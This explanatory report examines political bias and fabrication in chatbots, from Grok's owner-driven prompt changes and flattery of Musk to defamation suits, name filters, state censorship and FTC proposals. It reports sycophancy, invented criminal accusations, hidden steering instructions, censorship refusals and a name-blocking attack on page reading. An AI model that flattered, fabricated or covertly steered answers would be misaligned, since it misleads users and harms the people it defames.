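Reporters could rerun only the prompts they had, but xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on unpublished instructions. Running a prompt through the API also leaves out the X thread that Grok would normally be answering.

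The gap between the two versions may help explain why Americans in Hall's later round of ratings saw Grok as the most left-leaning model, even though the *Times* had found a shift to the right. If his team used the version without the editorial instructions, the raters were judging something quite different from what X users saw.

Grok's history shows that an owner can change a chatbot's political answers within days with a few sentences of instructions, and that the results are hard to predict. It isn't evidence of how often this happens at other companies. No other large developer has an owner who argues with the product on his own social network, and most publish less about their instructions. A company that made similar changes quietly would leave no comparable public record, so the number of known incidents at xAI is a poor guide to whether it interferes more than its competitors do.

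### Answers about Musk himself

In November 2025, suspicion of personal bias turned to Grok's flattery of Musk. Novak (2026) recalls in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* that Grok told users Musk was smarter than Albert Einstein and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Users then competed to get the most ridiculous compliment. Musk said Grok had been manipulated by "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to make it misbehave, and many of the replies disappeared.

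Adversarial questions probably explain the silliest replies, since asking whether Musk would win an absurd contest invites an absurd answer. They don't explain why Musk kept beating such different opponents. Musk's explanation leaves open whether Grok would have praised anyone users put forward, which would be ordinary sycophancy, or only Musk, which would mean that something in its training or instructions favoured him. Asking the same questions with another billionaire's name in place of his would test this.

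Complaints from the right also continued. In November 2025 PJ Media (2025), a conservative outlet, gave Grok sample ballots and complained that it recommended voting for the Democratic side. One ballot covered Proposition 50, a California measure on congressional district boundaries. Grok said it could not vote for the user but offered a recommendation based on a "truth-seeking view". A one-sided answer is unsurprising when a user asks how to fill in a ballot, but calling it "truth-seeking" makes a political judgement sound like a factual finding.

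A year later, Grok faced the opposite complaint. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo reported that Grok 4.7, when told to name one candidate in each midterm race, chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). The sources Grok found may have mattered more than any prompt. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers and posts on X in 41%. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026).

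Begeek adds that the researchers noticed extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of Grok's requests. So more than a year after xAI began publishing prompts, outsiders still couldn't be sure they had seen everything that influenced an answer, though this doesn't show that the hidden instructions favoured Republicans. xAI did not respond to questions about the study in time for the first news report.

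Grok continued to contradict its owner. When Musk said in July 2026 that he would use Grok to remake Christopher Nolan's film *The Odyssey*, Grok gave the plan "low odds", according to *'Low odds'* (2026) from Raw Story, an outlet hostile to Musk. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes a November exchange in which Musk replied to a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade and asked Grok whether the meme's claims were true. Grok called them "mostly accurate". When another user asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account, Grok said yes, quoted the account's praise of Nazis and added that Musk had replied to it and reposted it several times before.

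The second answer was unflattering, but anyone can check it because it rested on quoted posts and visible replies. If Musk's earlier instructions had made Grok loyal to him in general, this answer would be unexpected. But together the two replies could also be sycophancy towards each person who asked, and two exchanges are too few to tell.

Novak wrote about complaints that users had sent to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, about Grok. One user wrote, "I want everything completely uncensored". Some customers evidently object to Grok's restrictions more than to its politics, and xAI probably attracts more of them than its rivals do because it advertises Grok as rebellious.

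### Users who ask Grok to check a post

Most of Grok's exchanges on X attract far less attention than these. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that 36.6% of users' requests were for general information and 17.8% were to check whether a specific claim was true. Most users called on Grok only once, typically about five hours after a conversation had begun, and its replies reached limited audiences. A few screenshots of Grok offending one side or the other are therefore a poor sample of what it tells people.

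*Fact-check?* (2026) collected a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and used phrases such as "is this true". It recovered Grok's answers to 36,053 requests, which it gives as 75.3% of the sample. That implies about 48,000 requests in the sample and about 480,000 on X in those two months, not counting other languages or differently worded questions. Of the posts users asked about that were still available, only 15.5% were replies, so people mostly wanted to check the post that had started a conversation.

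*Fact-check?* compares Grok with Community Notes, X's system in which users write corrections and other users vote on whether they are helpful. According to its documentation, X plans to let a note earn "Helpful" status for saying that a post is not misleading. Until then, Community Notes can show that a post is wrong but, unlike Grok, has no equivalent way to confirm that a post is right. Grok could therefore seem less hostile to users whose claims are sometimes true, but only if they already trust it.

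Many users lose that trust when Grok contradicts them. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Has a Problem* described Trump supporters who grew angry in May 2025 when Grok disagreed with them about tariffs and the alleged gang ties of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the administration had wrongly deported. Some argued with it at length. The article mocks them and gives no count, so it shows that such reactions occur but not how common they are.

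One user asked Grok why Trump's supporters liked its answers less as it got smarter. Grok replied that xAI had "tried to train me to appeal to the right". A chatbot cannot reliably report how its maker trained it, and the user's question had already supplied the premise, but many people shared the reply as a confession. In August 2025, after X briefly suspended Grok's account and Grok gave users a political explanation, Musk likewise said that it "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

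Bringing in Grok may make an argument between two people less personal. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compares the replies to 50 corrections that used Grok with the replies to 50 that people wrote themselves, and presents Grok as a way to correct someone without drawing abuse. An angry reader can dismiss the chatbot as biased instead of insulting the person who tagged it. However, the researchers found the corrections by searching X and did not assign them at random, so the people who tagged Grok may already have been more polite. They also included only corrections that had received a reply, which leaves out people who accepted a correction without replying.

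The five topics were election denial, vaccines, immigration and crime, climate change denial, and claims that mass shootings were staged. In the United States, false claims about most of these topics come more often from the right, so the comparison provides little evidence about how people on the left react when Grok's answers contradict them.

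## Demands from people and governments about answers that concern them

Elon Musk could get Grok's answers about him changed because his company wrote the chatbot's instructions. Anyone else who objects to an answer has to persuade the developer, a regulator or a court. The individuals who have pressed hardest mostly complained of false claims that they had committed crimes, while governments have more often objected to opinions, insults and embarrassing facts.

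### Robby Starbuck against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck is an American activist known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes. In August 2024 he discovered that Meta's chatbot was generating false claims that he had taken part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol, according to Fortune (2025). He sued Meta for defamation in April 2025. Defamation is a false statement of fact about someone, made to another person, that damages their reputation, so accurate statements and pure opinions don't qualify.

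In August 2025, Meta settled a lawsuit that Robby Starbuck had brought over a false factual claim. The settlement gave him a say in how Meta's AI handles politics generally. Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that he agreed to advise the company on preventing bias in its AI. He had sought $5 million, and Meta did not disclose whether it paid him anything, according to Attitude, a British LGBTQ magazine. In a joint statement, Meta and Starbuck said the company had made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and political bias.

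In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google for $15 million. A Google spokesperson, quoted in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, replied that the claims mostly concerned errors by Bard, an earlier chatbot, which the company had "addressed in 2023". That doesn't fit the 22 answers Starbuck sued over. Judge Adams lists them in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), all dated between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include accusations that he committed sexual assault, abused an ex-wife who does not exist and shot a man in the leg. Four repeat the claim about the Capitol riot. Google does not contend that any of the 22 is true.

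Starbuck had complained long before that, tagging Google in posts on X in December 2023 and February 2024. He says a Google employee who tried to help him wrote that she had failed and had resigned. He then sent letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and Google's legal department received them.

These warnings matter because a public figure suing for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Software can't have that state of mind, so the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had it. Ignoring a specific warning can be evidence that they did.

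Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named "a single person who was actually misled", as Brittain (2025) reports in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*. Adams refused on July 24, 2026. At this stage, a Delaware court takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true and asks only whether he could possibly win. Adams therefore accepted that two statements Starbuck attributes to Google's own AI could be true. The first was that the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and the second was that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike.

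Neither statement is good evidence, because a chatbot that can make up an ex-wife can also make up an audience, and its account of its own design is no more trustworthy than Grok's was. The ruling lets Starbuck look for better evidence in Google's records. It doesn't establish that Google defamed him. Nor does it establish that an AI's answer can be defamatory, because Google conceded that point for the purposes of its motion.

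### Why OpenAI won and Google has not

OpenAI had defeated a similar claim in a Georgia court in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT wrongly said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Google relied heavily on the Georgia decision, but Adams found the two cases too different.

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google |
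|---|---|---|
| Stage | After both sides had gathered evidence | Before any evidence |
| Known readers | One journalist, who doubted the answer | Two unnamed people who asked Starbuck about it, and an alleged 2.8 million users |
| Warnings to users | In evidence | Not yet in evidence |
| Complaints to the developer beforehand | None shown | Posts on X and two letters |
| Harm | Walters conceded he had none | Emotional distress, including fear of attack |

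The Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. Dori (2025), in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, notes that ChatGPT had told the journalist it could not open the link he gave it and had no information from the period when the lawsuit began. Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the journalist knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented.

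Goldman points out that if disclaimers alone can defeat these claims, nobody will ever win one. The ruling is narrower, since it concerned an experienced user who had received specific warnings, unlike an employer who looks up a job applicant in a hurry and sees only a line of small print.

Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would generate false information. The court replied that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every error, no matter how much care it took, and instead judged OpenAI against the industry's usual practice. Goldman sees a drawback in this approach, because OpenAI is large enough to set the standard that courts then use to judge it, and smaller companies may struggle to meet that standard.

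After these two cases, it makes sense for someone defamed by a chatbot to tell the developer exactly what is false and record any repetition. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative and whose story was dramatised in the television series *Black Bird*, is trying something close to this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, kept making false claims about him until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google they were wrong. One claim was that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal judge let part of his case proceed in September, and he filed an amended complaint on October 14.

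The details resemble those of Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI. The software probably merged two men who appear in the same articles, which would be a mistake unrelated to politics.

### Senator Blackburn and the withdrawal of Gemma

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, raised Starbuck's case at a Senate hearing on October 29, 2025. She then learned that Gemma, a Google model that anyone can download, had generated a false scandal about her too. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma generated the claim that a state trooper had accused her of non-consensual acts during a 1987 campaign. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) wrote that no such accusation or trooper existed and that the campaign was in 1998. The news links in Gemma's answer led to error pages or unrelated stories.

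She called the answer defamation but did not sue, and in her letter she cited no law that obliged Google to act. She asked how the answer was produced, what Google had done about political bias, and how it would remove the false material and prevent more. She also told Google to "shut it down until you can control it". The hearing was about officials who had pressed technology companies into silencing Americans.

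Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said it did this because people who weren't developers had been asking factual questions of a model meant for developers, according to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*. Developers could still build Gemma into their own software.

Google's withdrawal of Gemma did not satisfy Senator Marsha Blackburn. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), published by her office, quotes a second letter in which she wrote that users had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times and that the withdrawal did nothing about those copies. She was right about the copies, because Google can stop offering a model but can't change one that people have already downloaded. She also observed that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google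 could have prevented the error. Gemini's answer shows that Google could do better in at least one product, but not that it could make a small downloadable model equally reliable, because Gemini is larger and Google can put other software around it.

Two invented stories about conservatives show that Gemma makes things up, but they aren't enough to support Blackburn's claim that Google's models disproportionately target conservatives. To find a bias, someone would have to ask Gemma the same question about many Republicans and Democrats of similar prominence and compare how often it made something up about each group. Blackburn's letters don't include such a comparison.

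Blackburn was entitled to have a vile falsehood about her corrected. But she is also a senator with influence over the laws that govern Google, and by her second letter she was demanding that it shut down its AI models completely. That would have suppressed true answers about her as well as the false one, so she was using political power as well as seeking a correction.

### A false biography in Norway

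Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data-protection authority (noyb, 2025).

European data-protection law suits such a case better than defamation law. The complaint rests on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable" step to erase or correct errors. Holmen doesn't have to prove malice, and his complaint names nobody else who read the answer. Breaches of the GDPR can bring fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's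 defamatory AI hallucinations*.

noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false answer, adjust its model to give accurate ones and limit its use of Holmen's data in the meantime. It also suggested a fine. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead, and noyb still listed the case as pending a year and eight months after filing it. The law may be easier to satisfy than American defamation law, but it hasn't been quick.

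By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) attributes this to a new version that searches the web when someone asks about a person. Keene's case suggests that searching doesn't reliably prevent such errors. Google's AI Overviews are built on search results, yet one cited Wikipedia for the claim that he had a life sentence, which he alleges the Wikipedia article did not say.

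### Why a model is harder to correct than a web page

An editor can find a false sentence on a web page and replace it, but a language model has no stored sentence about Holmen. It has billions of numbers, called weights, from which it computes how likely each possible next word is, given the question and the words it has already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

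P(answer) = P(word 1 | question) × P(word 2 | question, word 1) × P(word 3 | question, words 1–2) × …

ChatGPT's answer began by saying that Holmen "gained attention due to a tragic event". The model may have started that way because text explaining who someone is usually concerns a person in the news. After those words, a death, a trial and a sentencing were all likely to follow. The result looked like a news report, but no such report existed.

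noyb worries that the false data may remain in the training set. In this case there may never have been any to remove. The answer got Holmen's home town and the number of his sons right, which might mean that the model had seen something about him, but Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a guess could have produced it. Deleting a document doesn't help if the model made up the story itself.

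Developers can train the model further on correct answers about a person. This also affects other answers, and it may not fully work, because a differently worded question can still produce the false story. The repair is also hard to check because the answers vary. If a model still gives the false story 1% of the time, someone who asks it 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it and wrongly concluding that the problem is gone.

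In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI about a public figure's wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it in response to certain prompts. noyb argues that this isn't enough, because the GDPR covers data a company holds as well as data it shows. It is hard to say whether a model's weights "hold" a date of birth that nobody can locate in them, and regulators will have to decide.

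### Name filters

A developer that can't reliably correct an answer can still stop it from reaching the user. In late 2024 people noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. Willison (2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Several of these men had complained about false answers. Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed a bribery scandal, and ChatGPT had described him as one of the culprits. He settled with OpenAI out of court.

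An article preserved in the AI Incident Database attributes the behaviour to an output filter with a fixed list of names. Two details support this. Willison notes that the problem affected the ChatGPT apps but not OpenAI's programming interface for developers, so the cause lay outside the model. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* describes a user who asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The chat still failed, although the forbidden name would have appeared only in the reply.

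A filter of this kind matches only the letters of a name, so it blocks answers that mention any David Mayer. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* estimates that hundreds or thousands of people share the name, and gives the example of a teacher who wants help with a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. It also describes a possible attack in which someone adds a blocked name to a web page to stop ChatGPT from reading the page.

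The filter also hides accurate answers about the person it is supposed to protect. A user could no longer learn from ChatGPT that Hood had been a whistleblower. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, compared the effect to the Windows error screen known as the "blue screen of death" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI soon unblocked the name David Mayer but left the other five names blocked. A more careful filter could block a name only when it appears with a particular accusation. This would avoid blocking most people who share the name, but it would probably also block a sentence explaining that the accusation was false.

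A name filter is a tempting response to a legal threat because it costs little, works immediately, and lets a company show that it acted on a specific warning. The people who lose access to accurate answers seldom know why and have no grounds to threaten a lawsuit.

### Opinions about presidents and prime ministers

The individuals above didn't have to argue about values, because nobody defended the answers as true. Officials who object to a chatbot's opinion of a politician have a weaker claim to a correction than those individuals do.

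In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that several chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. He thought this absurd because Trump had moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. He demanded internal records about how the companies select or suppress information, citing Missouri's consumer-protection law, which forbids deceptive business practices.

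The rankings came from a conservative website's test of six chatbots. Three put Trump last, and Grok and DeepSeek put him first. Microsoft's Copilot declined to rank anyone, but Bailey still demanded that Microsoft explain its chatbot's ranking. The test was far too small to reveal a systematic slant.

A chatbot should correct any factual errors behind a ranking like this. The order itself depends on how much weight someone gives to an embassy, a speech or the number of attacks on Jews during a presidency, so no record can prove it wrong. Consumer-protection law might reasonably apply if a company advertised its chatbot as neutral knowing it wasn't. But Bailey was using the powers of his office to defend a sitting president from his own party against an unfavourable opinion. The easiest ways for a company to avoid further letters would be to refuse such questions or move Trump up the list,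 and neither would make its chatbot more accurate. Bailey left office in September 2025 for a senior post at the FBI.

India's government had made a similar objection in February 2024, two months before a general election. A user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that critics had accused him of policies that some experts called fascist, but it gave more guarded answers to the same question about Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said Gemini had violated India's information-technology rules and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini might be unreliable on political topics.

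The answer about Modi was unfavourable, but it accurately reported what some critics say. The comparison with Trump and Zelensky was a fairer complaint, since a chatbot should apply the same caution to every leader. Google could have fixed that by giving equally full answers about all three. But Chandrasekhar treated the answer as unlawful, which gave Google a strong reason to say less about Modi. A week later, his ministry advised platforms to get the government's permission before releasing unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models. It dropped the permission requirement within about two weeks, after the industry protested.

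### Insults in Turkey and Poland

In July 2025, the chatbot Grok insulted Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and the country's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and a court ordered a block on about 50 Grok posts, but not on the whole chatbot. The prosecutors cited public order under Turkey's internet law. Insulting the president is also a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison.

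Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report Grok to the European Commission after it was rude about Polish politicians. The Commission can fine large platforms that fail to control the risks their services create. Gawkowski argued that freedom of speech belongs to people, not to artificial intelligence. The Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok in January 2026, but over sexualised images of real people.

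Few people would object to removing Grok's obscenities about Erdoğan's mother, and a developer could do so under a rule that protects everyone equally. But Turkey's order removed them under a law that gives the head of state special protection and that prosecutors have often used against ordinary critics. Poland's complaint is less worrying because it went to an outside regulator and was about how X manages its chatbot. Even so, Gawkowski served in the government of Prime Minister Donald Tusk, who was one of Grok's targets.

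### Accurate answers that China forbids

China's government sets rules in advance for what chatbots may say. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image. The measures also forbid some things that most countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism. But the ban on harming the country's image covers true statements too, so Chinese developers have to prevent answers such as an accurate account of how soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989.

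In 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a technical standard that set tests for these duties. Developers must prepare at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also prepare another 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and leaders, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second test is meant to stop developers from simply making their models refuse every political question. A model can pass both tests by declining to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and answering questions about the Communist Party's achievements in approved terms.

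In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about sensitive subjects in Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. These rates are weak evidence of how often Chinese models refuse questions on other political subjects, such as American tariffs. The study also tested older versions of the models, and newer ones may behave differently.

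Censored training text could explain some of the gap, since Chinese models are trained partly on text from the Chinese internet, where censors have already removed much of this material. But the Chinese models also refused more often when Pan and Xu asked in English, which suggests that their developers adjusted them deliberately.

Refusal rates also don't count false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in custody, as a Japanese scientist. A user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt this, whereas a refusal would at least show that something was missing.

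## United States federal action on ideological bias in AI

The United States has no federal law like China's that dictates what chatbots may say about politics, and courts would almost certainly strike one down. Since July 2025, President Trump's administration has instead set conditions for the AI models that federal agencies buy. These bind only companies that want to sell to the government. The administration has also proposed treating hidden ideological steering as consumer deception, which would affect every company that sells AI to Americans.

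### Conditions for selling to the government

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In it he complained that one model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures, and that another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but would celebrate those of other races. The first complaint is about false answers and the second is about unequal treatment, and both are fair if the models behaved as he described.

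The order allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model not to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

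The neutrality rule covers only bias that developers introduce "intentionally," so a left-wing lean that a model picked up from its training text by accident does not break it. The rule also allows a deliberate slant if the developer is open about it, for instance by disclosing the system prompt.

The rule covers slants in either direction, but all of Trump's examples of unwelcome ideas, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", come from the left. A civil servant may well need a chatbot to explain the research on unconscious bias in hiring. The order allows this when the user asks for it, but a cautious vendor might still train its model to say as little as possible about the subject.

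Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts. If a vendor violates the principles and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the detailed guidance on December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. An agency must obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. It can also ask about training, system prompts, filters and the results of bias tests. Several developers published such tests in the months after the July order.

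OMB did not prescribe a particular test or a passing score, so vendors mostly have to complete paperwork and respond to reports. An official who dislikes an answer about voter ID can report it as biased, and the agency then has to decide whether the answer is biased or the official misjudged it.

### What Trump asked of the FTC

In the July order, Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". On the day OMB issued its guidance, he signed Executive Order 14365, aimed mainly at state AI laws. It gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, 90 days to issue a policy statement on AI explaining when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models".

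The FTC missed that deadline by more than three months. On July 1, 2026, its commissioners voted 2–0 to publish a proposed statement and invite comments (FTC, 2026). The statement rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. The FTC had used Section 5 against AI companies before, but mostly over false claims about what a product could do. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, gives the example of DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

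### The FTC's argument in four steps

The law firm Steptoe sets out the reasoning in detail, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. AI companies promise accuracy. They have told customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers rely on that promise. The FTC cites one developer's finding that people accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
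3. A company may deliberately steer its answers towards some other goal without telling users. The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort facts in order to correct "historical injustices".
4. Hidden steering is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decisions, which is the legal test for deception. The company may therefore have violated Section 5, whatever its motive.

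Another law firm, Spencer Fane (2026), lists a further example of steering, in which a chatbot avoids politically sensitive topics without the company telling users. The FTC could therefore treat some suppression as deceptive. Openly refusing to answer would be safer for the company than giving a vague answer about something else.

The FTC's legal theory covers only deliberate design choices, not unintended errors. If a chatbot invents a court case because the technology is unreliable, that alone doesn't violate Section 5 of the FTC Act.

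A company can also avoid liability by telling users clearly and repeatedly that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they asked for. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and more surprising objectives require more prominent notice. The FTC gives little guidance on what disclosure would be sufficient in practice.

### Colorado's AI law

The FTC names Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as one state law that might push companies into deception. According to Reed Smith (2026), the FTC objects that the act can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products. A company might falsify results to avoid that liability, and the FTC says that obeying a state law would be no defence. It adds that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5 and is invalid to that extent.

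Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, and the FTC's criticisms seem to cover both versions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the "broad duty" the FTC describes came from the repealed version and would have applied only in limited circumstances. But Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces an FTC summary that refers to the "recently revised" act.

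Neither version has much to do with political answers. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, explains that such laws cover decisions about things like jobs, housing and credit. Using a program that rejects qualified women for a job is illegal, and a state can forbid it without regulating anyone's speech. The ACLU also disputes the assumption that anti-discrimination rules make AI less accurate. It cites a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men applied for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

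Letting companies comply through disclosure also weakens the FTC's claim to override Colorado's law. Federal law overrides a state law when nobody can obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress intended. Steptoe notes that a company could apparently obey both by telling users prominently that its system puts compliance with state law first. The FTC would then have to show that Colorado's law obstructs what Congress intended.

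### Has the FTC made the statement final?

The Federal Trade Commission had not finalized its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) by August 31, 2026, a month after comments closed. On that date the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as "Proposed policy statement; request for comments". The agency appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

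A final version would not bind companies as a regulation does. The FTC would still have to bring a case against a particular company and persuade a court to accept its reading of Section 5. But companies often change their behaviour to avoid an investigation, so even a proposal can affect what chatbots say.

### The case for federal action

The FTC's theory appeals to a reasonable intuition that customers aren't getting what they paid for if a company sells an adviser as accurate and secretly instructs it to favour one side. ZwillGen, which thinks the FTC misunderstands how AI works, still grants that the theory has "intuitive appeal". The remedy also looks modest, since a company could keep its slant if it told people about it.

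Customers can't easily protect themselves. Fisher, Feng and colleagues found that many people don't notice a chatbot's deliberate slant. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, cites research in which users of Google's AI summaries clicked on the sources only 1% of the time (FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026)). A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed with the FTC that consumers rely on what AI companies say publicly about their products.

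America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the statement "in full". It argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had programmed their models to treat progressive values as neutral truths, and that a reasonable customer would not expect a product advertised as reliable to take "overwhelmingly liberal positions". The rating studies give this some support, since Democrats as well as Republicans saw many models' answers as leaning left.

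In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance promised that American AI would be "free from ideological bias", as Fortune (2025) reported. He returned to the subject on December 1, 2026, in a speech at Samford University in Alabama. He said that, with the "possible exception" of Elon Musk, the creators of nearly every powerful model are extremely secular and extremely progressive. He asked of the machines, "who do they answer to?", and said that without accountability to the public, their creators "will embed their worldview into every search, every chat" and filter what people see (webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026)).

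Vance's question deserves an answer even from people who reject his politics. A few companies now answer questions for a large part of the electorate. Voters can't remove those companies' executives, and a slant too mild to notice in one conversation might still matter across millions of them. If developers had the opposite politics, many progressives would probably want some public check on them.

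His supporting example is weaker. He said Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender, but gave no details that would let anyone check this. The example would fit the FTC's theory well if Claude did not tell the homeowner, who wanted a description and lost part of it, but there was no deception if Claude explained the change and the homeowner accepted it.

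Vance's exception for Musk is also odd because xAI often changed Grok's instructions after Musk objected to its answers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, notes that Vance exempted the one developer "who's been caught doing it".

A larger gap in the supporters' case is that the FTC's theory requires deliberate steering, but the output tests and rating studies measure only the answers. As Gab's Arya showed, a company that wants a right-wing model can end up with one that leans left, so the answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can't establish the politics of either company's staff, let alone a plan to mislead anyone. Much of the slant that angers conservatives may therefore fall within the FTC's exemption for unintended results.

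FDD wants the FTC to go further. It reports that American models rely too heavily on foreign state media when answering questions about international conflicts, partly because those outlets publish a lot and are free to read. It wants companies to label answers that rely on such sources. Labels would give readers something specific to check without requiring the FTC to judge the answer. Although FDD supports FTC action, its senior AI fellow, Leah Siskind, said the agency was stretching Section 5 "well beyond its traditional role", according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*.

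### Accurate compared with what?

The FTC received more than 300 comments, and CyberScoop reports that most were critical, including some from conservative and free-market groups.

One objection is that there is no agreed measure of a chatbot's accuracy. In a joint comment, the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) contrast chatbots with programs that read medical scans. A scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, so doctors can count the program's mistakes. A chatbot's individual factual claims can also be right or wrong, but the groups argue that it makes no sense to call its behaviour as a whole accurate or inaccurate, just as it makes no sense for a search engine. A developer also couldn't return to an unaltered, truthful version of the model, because post-training always involves choices about what a good answer is.

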